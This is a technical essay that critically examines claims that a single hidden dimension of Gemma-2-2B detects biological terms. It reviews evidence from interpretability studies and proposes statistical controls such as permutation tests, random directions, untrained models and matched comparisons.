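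These findings are compatible because the studies used different models, layers and tasks, and measured different things. Rudman and colleagues found that a dimension's performance on its own was strongly correlated with its variance, which makes sense because a dimension can distinguish between inputs only if its value differs between them. Macocco and colleagues selected dimensions that are large on most inputs, and found that they act like a constant. A researcher looking for content should therefore pay more attention to how much a dimension varies than to how large it is on average.

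A dimension with unusually large values can also carry content. Villegas García's thesis *Protein Language Models* (2025) describes dimension 1542 of ESM2-3B, whose average is orders of magnitude above that of a typical dimension. It spikes on the tokens that mark the start and end of a protein, but it is also the best single dimension in layer 20 for identifying disordered regions, the parts of a protein with no fixed structure. Villegas García suggests that the model may treat these regions somewhat as a language model treats punctuation.

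The evidence for this is modest. The dimension's F1 score is only about 0.5, judging from the plot. If 30% of amino acids were disordered, labelling every amino acid as disordered would give an F1 of 0.46.

A model can evidently learn about proteins without massive activations. *Long-context Protein Language Modeling Using Bidirectional Mamba with Shared Projection Layers* (2024) reports activation values above 400 in a smaller ESM2 model, which is a transformer, but no massive activations in a protein model of similar size built on Mamba, a different architecture.

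### What the importance score selects

Roh and colleagues calculate a dimension's importance score from its average value over each prompt, regardless of how much the value varies between tokens. A dimension that equals 12 on every token therefore scores 12 whatever the text is about, while the score of a dimension that detects biological words perfectly depends on how often those words appear.

The table shows where four invented dimensions would rank among the published scores for high school biology if every prompt had 100 tokens.

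| Invented dimension | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 12 on every token | 12 | 6th to 10th |
| 2,044 on the opening marker, 0 elsewhere | 20.4 | 2nd to 5th |
| 44 on ten biological tokens, 0 elsewhere | 4.4 | 11th to 50th |
| 44 on three biological tokens, 0 elsewhere | 1.3 | 301st to 400th |

Roh and colleagues keep only the 100 largest dimensions, so their method would miss a smaller dimension even if it perfectly detected a narrow biological concept. A dimension could also rank in the top ten without containing any information.

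Dimensions 1393 and 535 are real examples. The published averages for the top five and top ten dimensions imply that 1393 scores above 30. Its values are about as negative on mathematics questions as on biology questions, so its score comes from an offset unrelated to biology. Dimension 535 scores between 12 and 17, and its spike on the opening marker would add 9.3 to its average in a 100-token prompt.

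Subtracting each dimension's average over a broad mix of text before ranking would remove most of these offsets. It would also remove the effect of the marker if the prompts had similar lengths.

### Dimension 334 against dimension 2106

Dimension 334 has a score of 115. In a 100-token prompt, its value of 2,044 on the marker contributes only about 20, assuming the dimension's average is positive in every layer. The other 95 or so must come from high values on ordinary tokens, so the dimension's value of 147 on "biology" is about 50 above its usual level. The dimension seems to combine a spike on the marker, a large offset nearly everywhere, and a smaller signal for the topic. The research on massive activations explains the spike and perhaps the offset, but not why the values are higher on topic words than on other words.

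The value of 325.6 on "The" probably depends more on the token's position than on the word. It occurs at the second token of every prompt, whereas "the" later in the lipid question has a value of only 120.8. Starting the prompt with a different word would show which matters more.

The marker always comes first, so its whole vector has to be identical in every prompt. The fact that its spike is the same in all four published examples is therefore no evidence about the spike's function. The same problem affects a test on Gemma-2-2B in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Replacing the massive activations with their averages left the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, at 8.05 on Wikipedia text. If the massive activations were all on the marker, their averages equaled the original values, so the replacement changed nothing.

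Dimension 2106 looks different from dimension 334. Its score is between about 11 and 14, and its highest published value is 48.6, so none of its known values is large enough to be a massive activation. Its peaks are also more than three times its average size, while the value for "biology" in dimension 334 is only about 1.3 times that dimension's average.

Roh and colleagues list only the highest values, so this evidence would miss a large negative value on the marker. A value of −1,200 there would produce a score of 12 in a 100-token prompt, even if the dimension averaged zero on everything else. The published variance makes this unlikely, because it is 80 on biology questions and a single value of −1,200 among 100 tokens would raise it above 14,000. This argument works only if the variance covers individual tokens and includes the marker, which Roh and colleagues don't specify. Printing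 the dimension's value on the marker would be a more direct check.

The two explanations make different predictions about what should happen to a large dimension in further tests.

| Test | If the dimension serves the machinery | If it carries biological content |
|---|---|---|
| Use legal texts or recipes instead of biology | Its average hardly changes | Its average moves towards a neutral level |
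| Leave out the opening marker | Its largest values disappear | Its values on words like "ATP" remain high |
| Fix it at its average value | The model answers as well as before | The model gets worse at biology |

The published results cover parts of the first two tests. Dimension 334 ranks first in both biology and mathematics, as the machinery explanation predicts. The extreme values in the base version of Gemma-2-2B also disappear without the marker. Dimension 2106 fits the content explanation better, because it drops out of the top ten on mathematics questions and its variance there is less than half its variance on biology questions.

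## What do the top-activating tokens show?

The size of dimension 2106 doesn't explain its apparent link to biology, but the evidence for that link is mostly lists of the tokens with the highest values in that dimension. In 2021, researchers at Google found that such lists can look just as meaningful for a randomly chosen direction.

### One dimension, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, which has 768 hidden dimensions (they call them neurons). BERT puts a marker at the start of each sentence, and they used the marker's vector as a summary of the sentence. They computed this vector for 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For a given dimension, they then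 read the ten sentences with the highest values in each collection.

On Quora, the top sentences for dimension 221 are questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they describe events on particular dates, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, they describe characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each list suggests a clear label, but the three labels have nothing obvious in common.

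To find out how typical this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any property shared by at least three sentences in a set. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether its sentences had been chosen at random or because they had the highest activations for some direction.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number examined | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern |
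|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a hidden dimension | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Top sentences resemble each other far more than random sentences do. But a random mixture of all 768 dimensions produces such patterns as often as a single dimension does, so a coherent list is not evidence that a dimension is dedicated to a concept. The samples are small, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the study gives no confidence intervals. Calculated by a standard method, the intervals are about 61% to 91% for dimensions and 66% to 91% for random directions, so dimensions could still be somewhat better or worse than random directions.

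Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per dimension. The patterns they wrote down for the question-answering passages included "Biology", "DNA", "Animals" and "Ecology". A researcher who had only that collection could have reported a biology dimension in BERT.

### Why the lists look meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is that each collection covers a narrow slice of English and occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. Using only the vectors, a simple classifier could tell most of the collections apart. The sentences that score highest on a dimension therefore come from a different region in each collection.

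The second cause is that similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours. A few unusual sentences also appear in many of the top-ten lists. On Quora, the most isolated 1% of sentences fill 48% of top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten for 56 dimensions. But removing the most isolated 10% did not end the illusion.

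The third is the annotators themselves. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

The study also distinguishes three ways a model could represent a concept. A *global* concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. A *dataset-level* concept has such a direction only within one dataset. A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction. If dimension 2106 tracks biology only in exam questions, it is at best a dataset-level direction, and it would be wrong to call it a biology detector without qualification.

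To look for global directions, the team sorted each collection's sentences into five equal groups by their value on a dimension. They then tested whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, and only two of those orders pass the test, so a pair of a dimension and a word has a 1.7% chance of passing at random. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs passed. Only 1.9% passed in all four, but chance would give about one in 13 million if the collections were independent.

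BERT has some global directions, but most patterns found in one collection don't hold in the others. The words that passed the test most often were mostly grammatical, such as "can", "is" and "are". The test covered only 915 tokens that were reasonably common in all four collections, which would leave out most biological terms.

### The illusion in newer models

The BERT study used whole sentences and an older model, so its result might not apply to single tokens in Gemma 2. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found similar shifts in learned features when a language model described them using examples from several collections. One feature of Pythia-160M seemed to respond to product and service descriptions in three collections, but to disclosures and directives on Wikipedia.

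The description of another feature changed from biological pathogens to computer viruses when the examples came from code. Both descriptions predicted the feature's activations about equally well, which suggests that it tracks a broader idea of a virus or infection. Dimension 2106 could similarly track a broader concept that looks like biology only because the questions are about biology.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a modern counterpart of the random-direction control, comparing fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed frozen. A language model wrote and tested descriptions of 200 learned features from each kind of autoencoder. The features of the frozen versions scored nearly as well, so a good score is weak evidence that training found a meaningful unit.

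Some units keep their meaning across very different inputs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that features learned from text alone also activated on images, although it calls this observation very preliminary.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that a varied dataset can help avoid the illusion. They studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia that promote one particular next word, using a dataset that includes code, books and academic writing. Each of their 50 sets of top prompts came from at least two parts of that dataset, and 37 came from three to five. They concede that a neuron could still reach its maximum in only one kind of text. The token lists for dimension 2106 come only from exam questions in the same format.

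### How much is 73%?

Of dimension 2106's top 100 tokens, 73% are biological, but this share is hard to interpret because Roh and colleagues don't report the base rate of biological tokens in the questions. The table shows the published shares divided by three possible base rates. A result of 1 means that the dimension's top tokens are no more biological than a random sample would be.

| Dimension | Biological share of top 100 | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50% |
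|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2106 (Gemma-2-2b-it) | 73% | 7.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 334 (Gemma-2-2b-it) | 84% | 8.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 3033 (Gemma-2-9b-it) | 64% | 6.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 3516 (Llama-3.1-8b-it) | 33% | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Even if half of all tokens were biological, a random sample of 100 independent tokens would include 73 or more biological ones only about twice in a million tries. High activations of dimension 2106 are therefore almost certainly associated with biological tokens, but the association could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

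The published question about lipids gives a rough estimate of the real base rate. About 15 of its 75 words, including the instructions, are biological (such as "glycerol", "fatty" and "hydrophobic"), or 20%. At that rate, biological terms would be about 3.7 times as common among dimension 2106's top-activating tokens as in the surrounding text.

But a fairer comparison might leave out words like "the" and "of", because dimension 1570 shows that a dimension can respond to content words in any subject. The question and its answer options have about 27 content words, of which 14 are biological. A dimension that responded equally to every content word would have a biological share of about 52% on this question. A share of 73% is only 1.4 times that base rate.

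Whatever the base rate, a high share of top-activating tokens in biology questions can't show that a dimension is specific to biology, because dimension 334, the topic marker, has an even higher share.

It is also unclear whether a repeated word counts once or many times. Roh and colleagues write that "chemistry" is the most frequent of dimension 334's highest tokens on chemistry questions, which suggests that repeats count. If so, "biology" could fill half of the dimension's list for biology questions, because it has the same high value in the first line of all 50 prompts. They must then have left out the opening "The", which has an even higher value and would leave too little room for 84 biological tokens. Dimension 2106 is less exposed to this problem, since "biology" isn't among its ten highest tokens on either sample question.

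If each token counts only once, the right base rate is biological terms' share of the distinct tokens in the questions. This is probably higher than their share of running text, because repeated words like "the" count only once, while each new question adds new biological terms.

### Who decided which tokens were biological?

GPT-4o-mini classified the tokens from a list, without the sentences they came from. There were two classes specific to the subject (terms and symbols) and 13 general ones, such as numbers, punctuation and common nouns. The model was instructed to prefer the subject classes, including for fragments of words.

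Many tokens are ambiguous without context. "Roots", one of the published examples for dimension 2106, can mean the roots of a plant or of an equation. "Ids" is the end of "Lipids" in the sample question, but it could also be short for "identifiers".

The share of biological tokens in the two published top-ten lists for dimension 2106 depends on how strictly a reader counts. A strict reader would count 14 of the 20 entries (70%), leaving out "H", "energy", "tails", "solid" and the fragments "ids" and "oids". A generous reader might accept everything except "solid" (95%). Even the strict count includes "acid" and "acids", which belong to chemistry as much as to biology.

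Generous labels are a problem here only because there is no base rate to compare with the share of top-activating tokens labeled biological. If GPT-4o-mini had applied the same rule to every token in the biology questions, the base rate would have risen too, and the comparison would have been fair.

The comparison with mathematics is also weakened because Roh and colleagues don't state whether GPT-4o-mini could assign tokens from mathematics questions to a biology class. The published instructions have a single slot for the subject's name, which they fill with the target subject. The subject classes in their results always match the subject of the questions, as one would expect if they offered one subject at a time.

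If the labeller had no classes for subjects other than the question's own, it would have had to label a word like "bacteria" as general in a mathematics problem about exponential growth. Some of the 54% of dimension 2106's top tokens labelled general on mathematics questions could then be biological terms. On biology questions, the labeller would also have had no chemistry or physics class for words such as "acid" and "energy", so the 73% figure would not distinguish biology from science in general.

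### Does a change between subjects answer this?

Two findings support the biology label for dimension 2106. It peaks mostly on general words in mathematics questions, and two other models have dimensions that look similar. The change between subjects distinguishes it from a topic marker like dimension 334. The change also makes a lenient labeller a less likely explanation, since the same model classified the tokens from both subjects.

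The change in dimension 2106's top tokens between subjects does not rule out the illusion described in the BERT study, where dimension 221 also changed its behaviour from one collection to another. To rule it out, one has to know whether dimension 2106 has higher values on biological tokens than on the general words that top its list in mathematics. In BERT, the ranges of the ten highest values overlapped in 38% of comparisons between two collections, so unrelated kinds of sentence often had similar values on the same dimension.

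Roh and colleagues don't give dimension 2106's highest values on mathematics questions. Its lower variance on those questions suggests that its peaks are lower too, but values can also vary little around a high average. The simplest check would be to rank the tokens from all subjects in one list. If the top tokens are still biological, the general words from the mathematics questions rank high only among the mathematics tokens.

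The results from other models suggest that the pattern doesn't depend on one model's training run, but they come from the same exam questions, so they can't show whether it depends on the questions. The team also picked these dimensions because their top tokens looked biological. If the base rate of biological terms were 30%, the top tokens for Llama's dimension 3516 would be hardly more biological than a random sample.

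Two dimensions with the same label may do different jobs. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 learned features that people had described by hand and found only 235 different descriptions. One description, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

### Testing a written description

Researchers have developed ways to test plain-language descriptions such as "responds to biological terminology." In 2023, a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL from text that activated them. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations, and the team scored the description by the correlation between predicted and real values. A later system made this generate-and-predict approach about 150 times cheaper, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the approach as still the usual one.

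*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger et al., 2023) checked 300 of the top-scoring neuron descriptions, those with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that matched the description and put them into sentences. The team also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether they matched the description.

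On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases they fired on fitted those descriptions. For example, a neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Higher scores from GPT-4 didn't go with better results (the correlation was −0.1).

The scores were misleading because GPT-4 computed each one from only ten examples, the five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". Half the description is wrong, but the score can reflect the error only if one of the five random examples contains "2001". If one example in 1,000 contains it, the error goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

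Oikarinen and colleagues later confirmed the weakness by showing that correlation passes their extra-labels test on an ordinary sample but fails it when half of the examples are top activations. A dimension that fired only on metabolism terms could therefore score very well as a detector of biological terms, because such a sample would rarely include words like "femur" and "pollen".

Newer studies have found the same kind of failure on unfamiliar text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that automatic descriptions of learned features that hold in well-represented languages often fail in others. For Serbian, the miss rate reached four times the within-language baseline. The miss rate also differed by a factor of up to 1.35 between Serbian written in Cyrillic and in Latin letters, which a difference in meaning can't explain.

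*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used descriptions to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Boltz-1 is a model that predicts protein structure. In a first test, a language model was given five stretches of protein, four on which a learned feature fired and one on which it didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 34% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A simple rule that used only the amino acids on which the feature fired was right 36% of the time. The language model had apparently recognised little beyond the amino acid itself, much as a labeller who sees tokens without their context can judge only the word.

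For the 17 features that passed, the researchers then tested the descriptions in two parts. Every claim about which amino acid a feature prefers held up, but only 11 of 16 testable claims about its context did. To test a claim about zinc-binding sites, for example, they compared histidines and cysteines at those sites with histidines and cysteines elsewhere. If they had used all amino acids for comparison, a feature that only recognises histidine and cysteine could have appeared to recognise zinc-binding sites. Comparing biological words with other content words, instead of with every token, corrects the same error for dimension 2106.

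### Beyond the top of the list

A list of the 100 top-activating tokens covers a tiny part of a dimension's activation range. The next table shows two invented dimensions, each tested on 10,000 tokens, 20% of them biological. The tokens are ranked by activation and split into five equal groups.

| Biological share | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
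| Dimension X | 4% | 8% | 14% | 26% | 48% | 73% |
| Dimension Y | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 73% |

The top 100 tokens for X and Y contain the same share of biological tokens, but only X's value is related to biology over its whole range. For Y, only the very highest values help identify biological tokens, and a token in the 90th percentile is no more likely to be biological than one in the 10th.

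Some recent methods use more than the top of one list of activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which studies image models, scores each neuron description on all 10,000 test inputs. *NeuronScope* (2026), which includes neurons from Gemma-2-2B, still starts from strong activations, but takes them from two collections, chat conversations and web text, and can assign a neuron several meanings.

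For dimension 2106, a researcher could run the model on biology exam questions, news reports and novels, and sort the tokens of each collection into fifths by activation. A person or model would then label a sample from every fifth, seeing each token in its sentence but not its activation. The labeller would choose from the same classes for every token, including biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. Comparing these labels with a second labeller's would show how often the judgement is subjective.

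If dimension 2106 encodes biological terms in general, the share of biological terms should rise from each fifth to the next in all three collections, both among all tokens and among content words alone. For a dimension unrelated to biology, a steady rise in all three collections would happen by chance about once in 1.7 million cases. If the share rose only in the exam questions, the dimension would be a dataset-level direction.

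## How are coincidence and confounds ruled out?

A coincidence or a confound could make dimension 2106 look like a biology detector when it isn't one. A coincidence is a pattern that appears in one sample of text and disappears in the next. A confound is a cause other than biological meaning that produces a stable pattern. For example, a dimension that responds to rare words will be high on "phosphorylation" in every sample because the word is rare. Testing on more text reveals a coincidence but makes a confound look more convincing, so the two need different tests.

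### Luck in a search of 2,304 dimensions

Suppose none of the 2,304 dimensions has any connection with biology, and a researcher tests each one for a difference between biology and mathematics questions. A test at the 1% level gives a false alarm once in 100 tries, so about 23 dimensions pass by chance. The largest difference is typically about 3.6 standard errors (a standard error is the usual size of a chance difference). If the researcher had tested that dimension alone, a difference that large would occur by chance only three times in 10,000.

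The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, each dimension has to pass at 0.05/2,304, or about 0.00002, which requires a difference of about 4.25 standard errors. A researcher who would report a dimension for any of MMLU's 57 subjects is running 131,328 tests, and about 1,300 of them would pass at the 1% level by chance.

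The same arithmetic applies to dimension 2106, where 73% of the top tokens are biological. With 100 independent tokens and a base rate of 50%, the chance of a result this high is about two in a million for one dimension and about 0.5% for at least one of 2,304. But if repeated and related words mean that the list provides only as much evidence as 20 independent tokens, a comparable result is 15 or more out of 20. That happens 2% of the time, so about 48 of the 2,304 dimensions would reach it by chance.

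The expected number of lucky lists depends on how many dimensions someone looked at before choosing one. Roh and colleagues ranked dimensions by size, without using the token lists. If they had then read the lists of only the ten largest, they should have expected 0.2 lucky lists in the 20-token case, not 48. This ranking gives their method an advantage over a search that uses labels.

### Shuffling whole prompts

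The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when dimensions rise and fall together, as those with massive activations do. A permutation test avoids this problem by measuring how large the best result of a search tends to be when the labels mean nothing. With 50 biology and 50 mathematics prompts, it would work like this:

1. Average each dimension over the tokens of each prompt, leaving out the opening marker. This gives 100 lists of 2,304 numbers.
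2. For each dimension, divide the difference between the two subjects' averages by its standard error.
3. Shuffle the 100 subject labels among the prompts, repeat step 2, and record the largest difference in either direction across all dimensions.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are 999 shuffles.

Dividing by the standard error keeps a few dimensions with very large values from producing the largest difference in every shuffle. If the largest difference in 4 of the 999 shuffles is at least as big as the candidate's real one, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.005. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula for testing interpretability results in general. The smallest p-value it can give is 1/(1 + the number of shuffles), so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 shuffles.

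Labels have to be shuffled by whole prompt because tokens from one prompt are not independent. They share a topic, and attention passes information between them. Suppose each prompt has 100 tokens, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1 on some dimension. The 5,000 biology tokens are then equivalent to about 460 independent ones, and the true standard error is 3.3 times what a token-by-token calculation gives. A difference that seemed to be six standard errors is actually 1.8. The opening lines are an extreme case. They are identical in every biology prompt, so the 50 activations on the word "biology" are copies of a single measurement.

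A large share of the dimensions here would probably pass even a correct permutation test, because biology and mathematics questions differ in many ways. A dimension that responded only to the word "biology" in the first line would pass easily.

### New questions and new training runs

Researchers can also guard against coincidence by choosing the dimension on one set of prompts and testing it on another. If the dimension stood out only by chance, its expected difference on the new prompts is zero. The second test involves only one dimension, so an ordinary 5% significance threshold is enough.

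Roh and colleagues could check for coincidence by using a second set of questions, the 50 biology questions they set aside for measuring accuracy. They would collect dimension 2106's top tokens on those questions and classify them in the same way. This check would not detect a confound, because the new questions have the same format and first line as the original ones.

Retraining the model from a different random starting point is a harder test. Dimensions are numbered arbitrarily, so the researcher would have to repeat the whole search and check whether the best dimension in the new model does as well on held-out text. The similar dimensions in Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama are partial evidence of this kind.

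Promising results often fail such tests. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) had an AI system propose and test 141 hypotheses about how the cell models scGPT and Geneformer arrange their gene vectors. One method of matching genes between the two models gave a rank correlation of 0.73 and beat its control in two of three tissues. When the system repeated the test with several random seeds, only two of nine results passed.

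### Random directions

The top-ten lists for single dimensions of BERT were no more coherent than those for random directions, and the same comparison has since undercut a claim about biological content. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. Depending on the layer, between 29% and 59% of the learned features matched at least one entry in databases of biological functions and interactions. Those percentages need a baseline before they can count as evidence that the autoencoders had found biological concepts.

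Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, compared learned features with random directions. They trained autoencoders with 1,024 features on scGPT and on smaller transformers of their own. As a baseline, they drew 1,024 random directions in the same space and set negative values to zero. They then checked whether the top genes for each feature and each random direction matched terms in two databases, Gene Ontology and Reactome.

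| Model and layer | Learned features with a match | Random directions with a match |
|---|---|---|
| scGPT, layer 6 | 40.4% | 43.3% |
| scGPT, layer 12 | 35.1% | 50.5% |
| Smaller transformer, layer 3 | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| Smaller transformer, layer 6 | 12.6% | 39.8% |

The random directions matched more often in every case. When the team trained a second autoencoder on the same scGPT activations, fewer than 5% of the first autoencoder's features had a close counterpart in the second. The training runs were short (about 2,000 steps for scGPT), so longer runs might give more stable features.

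The comparison shows that a match with a term list is poor evidence that a particular unit is special, but it doesn't show that scGPT lacks biological knowledge. Even a random direction gets its top genes from scGPT's vectors, and if related genes have similar vectors, the top of almost any direction will contain related genes. The databases also list thousands of overlapping terms, which gives each direction many chances to match one.

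The equivalent test for dimension 2106 is to rotate the residual stream at random and search the 2,304 new axes for the one that best detects biological words. The original dimensions have to be searched the same way, because comparing the best of them with an average random direction would favour the original. If the best rotated axis separates biological words from others just as well on held-out text, the model may still represent biology, but not in a dedicated dimension.

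Among tens of thousands of candidate features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a test on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in which a classifier uses only the best of about 74,000 autoencoder features. In one setting, its accuracy was 0.70 both for ordinary autoencoders and for ones whose decoder directions were random and fixed. It was 0.65 when the encoder directions were random and fixed.

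Raw dimensions of the same layer also scored 0.65 in the SAEBench version of this test, with only 2,304 candidates. This could mean the model's own axes are somewhat better than random ones, but the test is too noisy and the setups differ too much to be sure.

### Untrained models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats this demonstration with a BERT model with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, many of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the uncorrected 5% significance level.

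Correcting for multiple tests removes correlations that arise by chance, but some false findings are harder to remove. In an experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers still carry information about which words a review contains, so a probe can learn on its own that "awful" signals a negative review.

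The paper also tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. Before the first layer, the vectors for place names explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After passing through layers with random weights, they still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the model. Comparing them only with guessing would have overstated what the trained layers added, because some of the location information was already in the vocabulary table.

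This matters for dimension 2106 because a word's identity largely determines whether it is a biological term. A suitable control would keep Gemma's trained vocabulary table, replace the weights of its 26 layers with random ones, and repeat the search. If the best dimension found this way did just as well, the trained layers would have added nothing. Dimension 2106 could still carry information about biological words, but that information would come from the vocabulary table.

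Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with real and random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens activated it. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), these judgments scored similarly for real and random weights. Scores dropped to about chance only when each *occurrence* of a word got a new random vector. Giving each word a consistent vector is apparently enough to produce features that people can describe.

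However, the features of the model with random weights mostly responded to one word or a few, in both early and late layers, whereas the trained model's features covered more words in later layers. Top tokens as varied as "roots", "mitochondria" and "glycerol" are therefore some evidence that dimension 2106 encodes a biological concept. An untrained dimension can also have high values on many words, but there is no reason for those words to share a subject.

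### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe that uses many dimensions can also learn labels that the model doesn't represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "the" might always be a verb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

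Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. Selectivity is a property of the probe, not of a dimension. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could have reached almost the same accuracy by memorising words.

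Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

A threshold on one dimension can memorise very little, but a search over 2,304 dimensions can find one that fits the labels by chance. Suppose a researcher takes 40 words and labels 20 of them "biological" at random. For each dimension, the classifier puts the 20 words with the highest values in one group and the rest in the other. If the dimensions are independent, the best one will typically get 30 to 32 of the 40 words right, or 75% to 80%. With 400 words, the best dimension gets only about 59% right. Researchers should therefore compare the accuracy of a biology dimension with the best accuracy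 from the same search on random labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so the best possible classifier is one that memorises each word's label. This objection is weaker for biological terms, because most of them are biological wherever they appear.

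*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task is due to the probe alone. Its method scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is ambiguous because a model's vectors identify words, which helps with any task that depends on word identity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes low selectivity to mean that researchers can't tell what the probe used, a weaker claim than saying the concept is absent.

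### What else differs between biology and mathematics

Shuffling the labels can't detect a confound, because it breaks the label's link to the confound as well as to the subject. To detect one, researchers need examples that differ in subject but are otherwise alike. Biology and mathematics questions are a poor pair because they also differ in other ways.

| What differs | How it could mislead | Matched test |
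|---|---|---|
| First line names the subject | Attention carries "biology" to later words | Put the mathematics first line on biology questions |
| Digits | A dimension that is low on digits looks high on biology | Spell out the numbers |
| LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas | The dimension is low on backslashes and brackets | Write the formulas in words |
| Length | The opening marker weighs more in short prompts | Pair questions with equal numbers of tokens |
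| Word frequency | The dimension responds to rare words | Compare with equally rare words from law or music |
| Rare word pieces | It responds to fragments such as "kary" | Compare with fragments of words from other subjects |
| Position | Technical words come after the opening lines | Put the same word early and late in a prompt |

Prompt length alone can create a large difference in a dimension's average between subjects. Dimension 535's spike on the opening marker adds 9.3 to its average in a prompt of 100 tokens but 4.7 in one of 200. If mathematics questions were twice as long as biology questions, this spike would make dimension 535 appear to respond more strongly to biology.

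Comparing words within one prompt removes some of these confounds, as comparing amino acids within one protein does for protein models. In the question about lipids, "glycerol" and "the" share the same first line and prompt length, so neither the first line nor the length alone can explain why "glycerol" ranks higher on dimension 2106. Frequency, word pieces and position remain possible explanations. The dimension's top tokens on mathematics questions are mostly general words, which is some evidence against frequency, because a detector of rare words should have picked out mathematical terms.

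### Choosing what to compare with

In Gurnee and colleagues' politician example, each set of negative examples left a different alternative explanation open. They describe this as a tension, because the negative examples should separate the concept from everything that tends to accompany it.

A test for biological terms works better if it varies the word and the passage separately. If all the biological words come from biology passages and are compared only with other technical words, a dimension that tracks the passage's topic would pass. Comparing them with random words would let through any dimension that responds to technical vocabulary. The ordinary words should be content words about as rare as the biological ones. The values below are invented.

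| Word and passage | Vocabulary dimension | Topic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Biological word in a biology question | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary word in a biology question | 12 | 35 |
| Biological word in a novel | 38 | 15 |
| Ordinary word in a novel | 10 | 10 |

The first and last rows differ by 30 on both dimensions, so comparing only those rows would not distinguish the dimensions. The middle rows show that changing the word moves the vocabulary dimension by 28 and the topic dimension by only 5, while changing the passage moves the vocabulary dimension by 2 and the topic dimension by 25.

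Text for both middle rows is easy to write. A researcher could put biological words into fiction, as in "He kept the enzyme in a jar behind the piano," or ask biology questions without technical terms, such as "Why do brothers and sisters often look alike?" If dimension 2106 encodes biological vocabulary, its value should be high on "enzyme" and low throughout the question about siblings.

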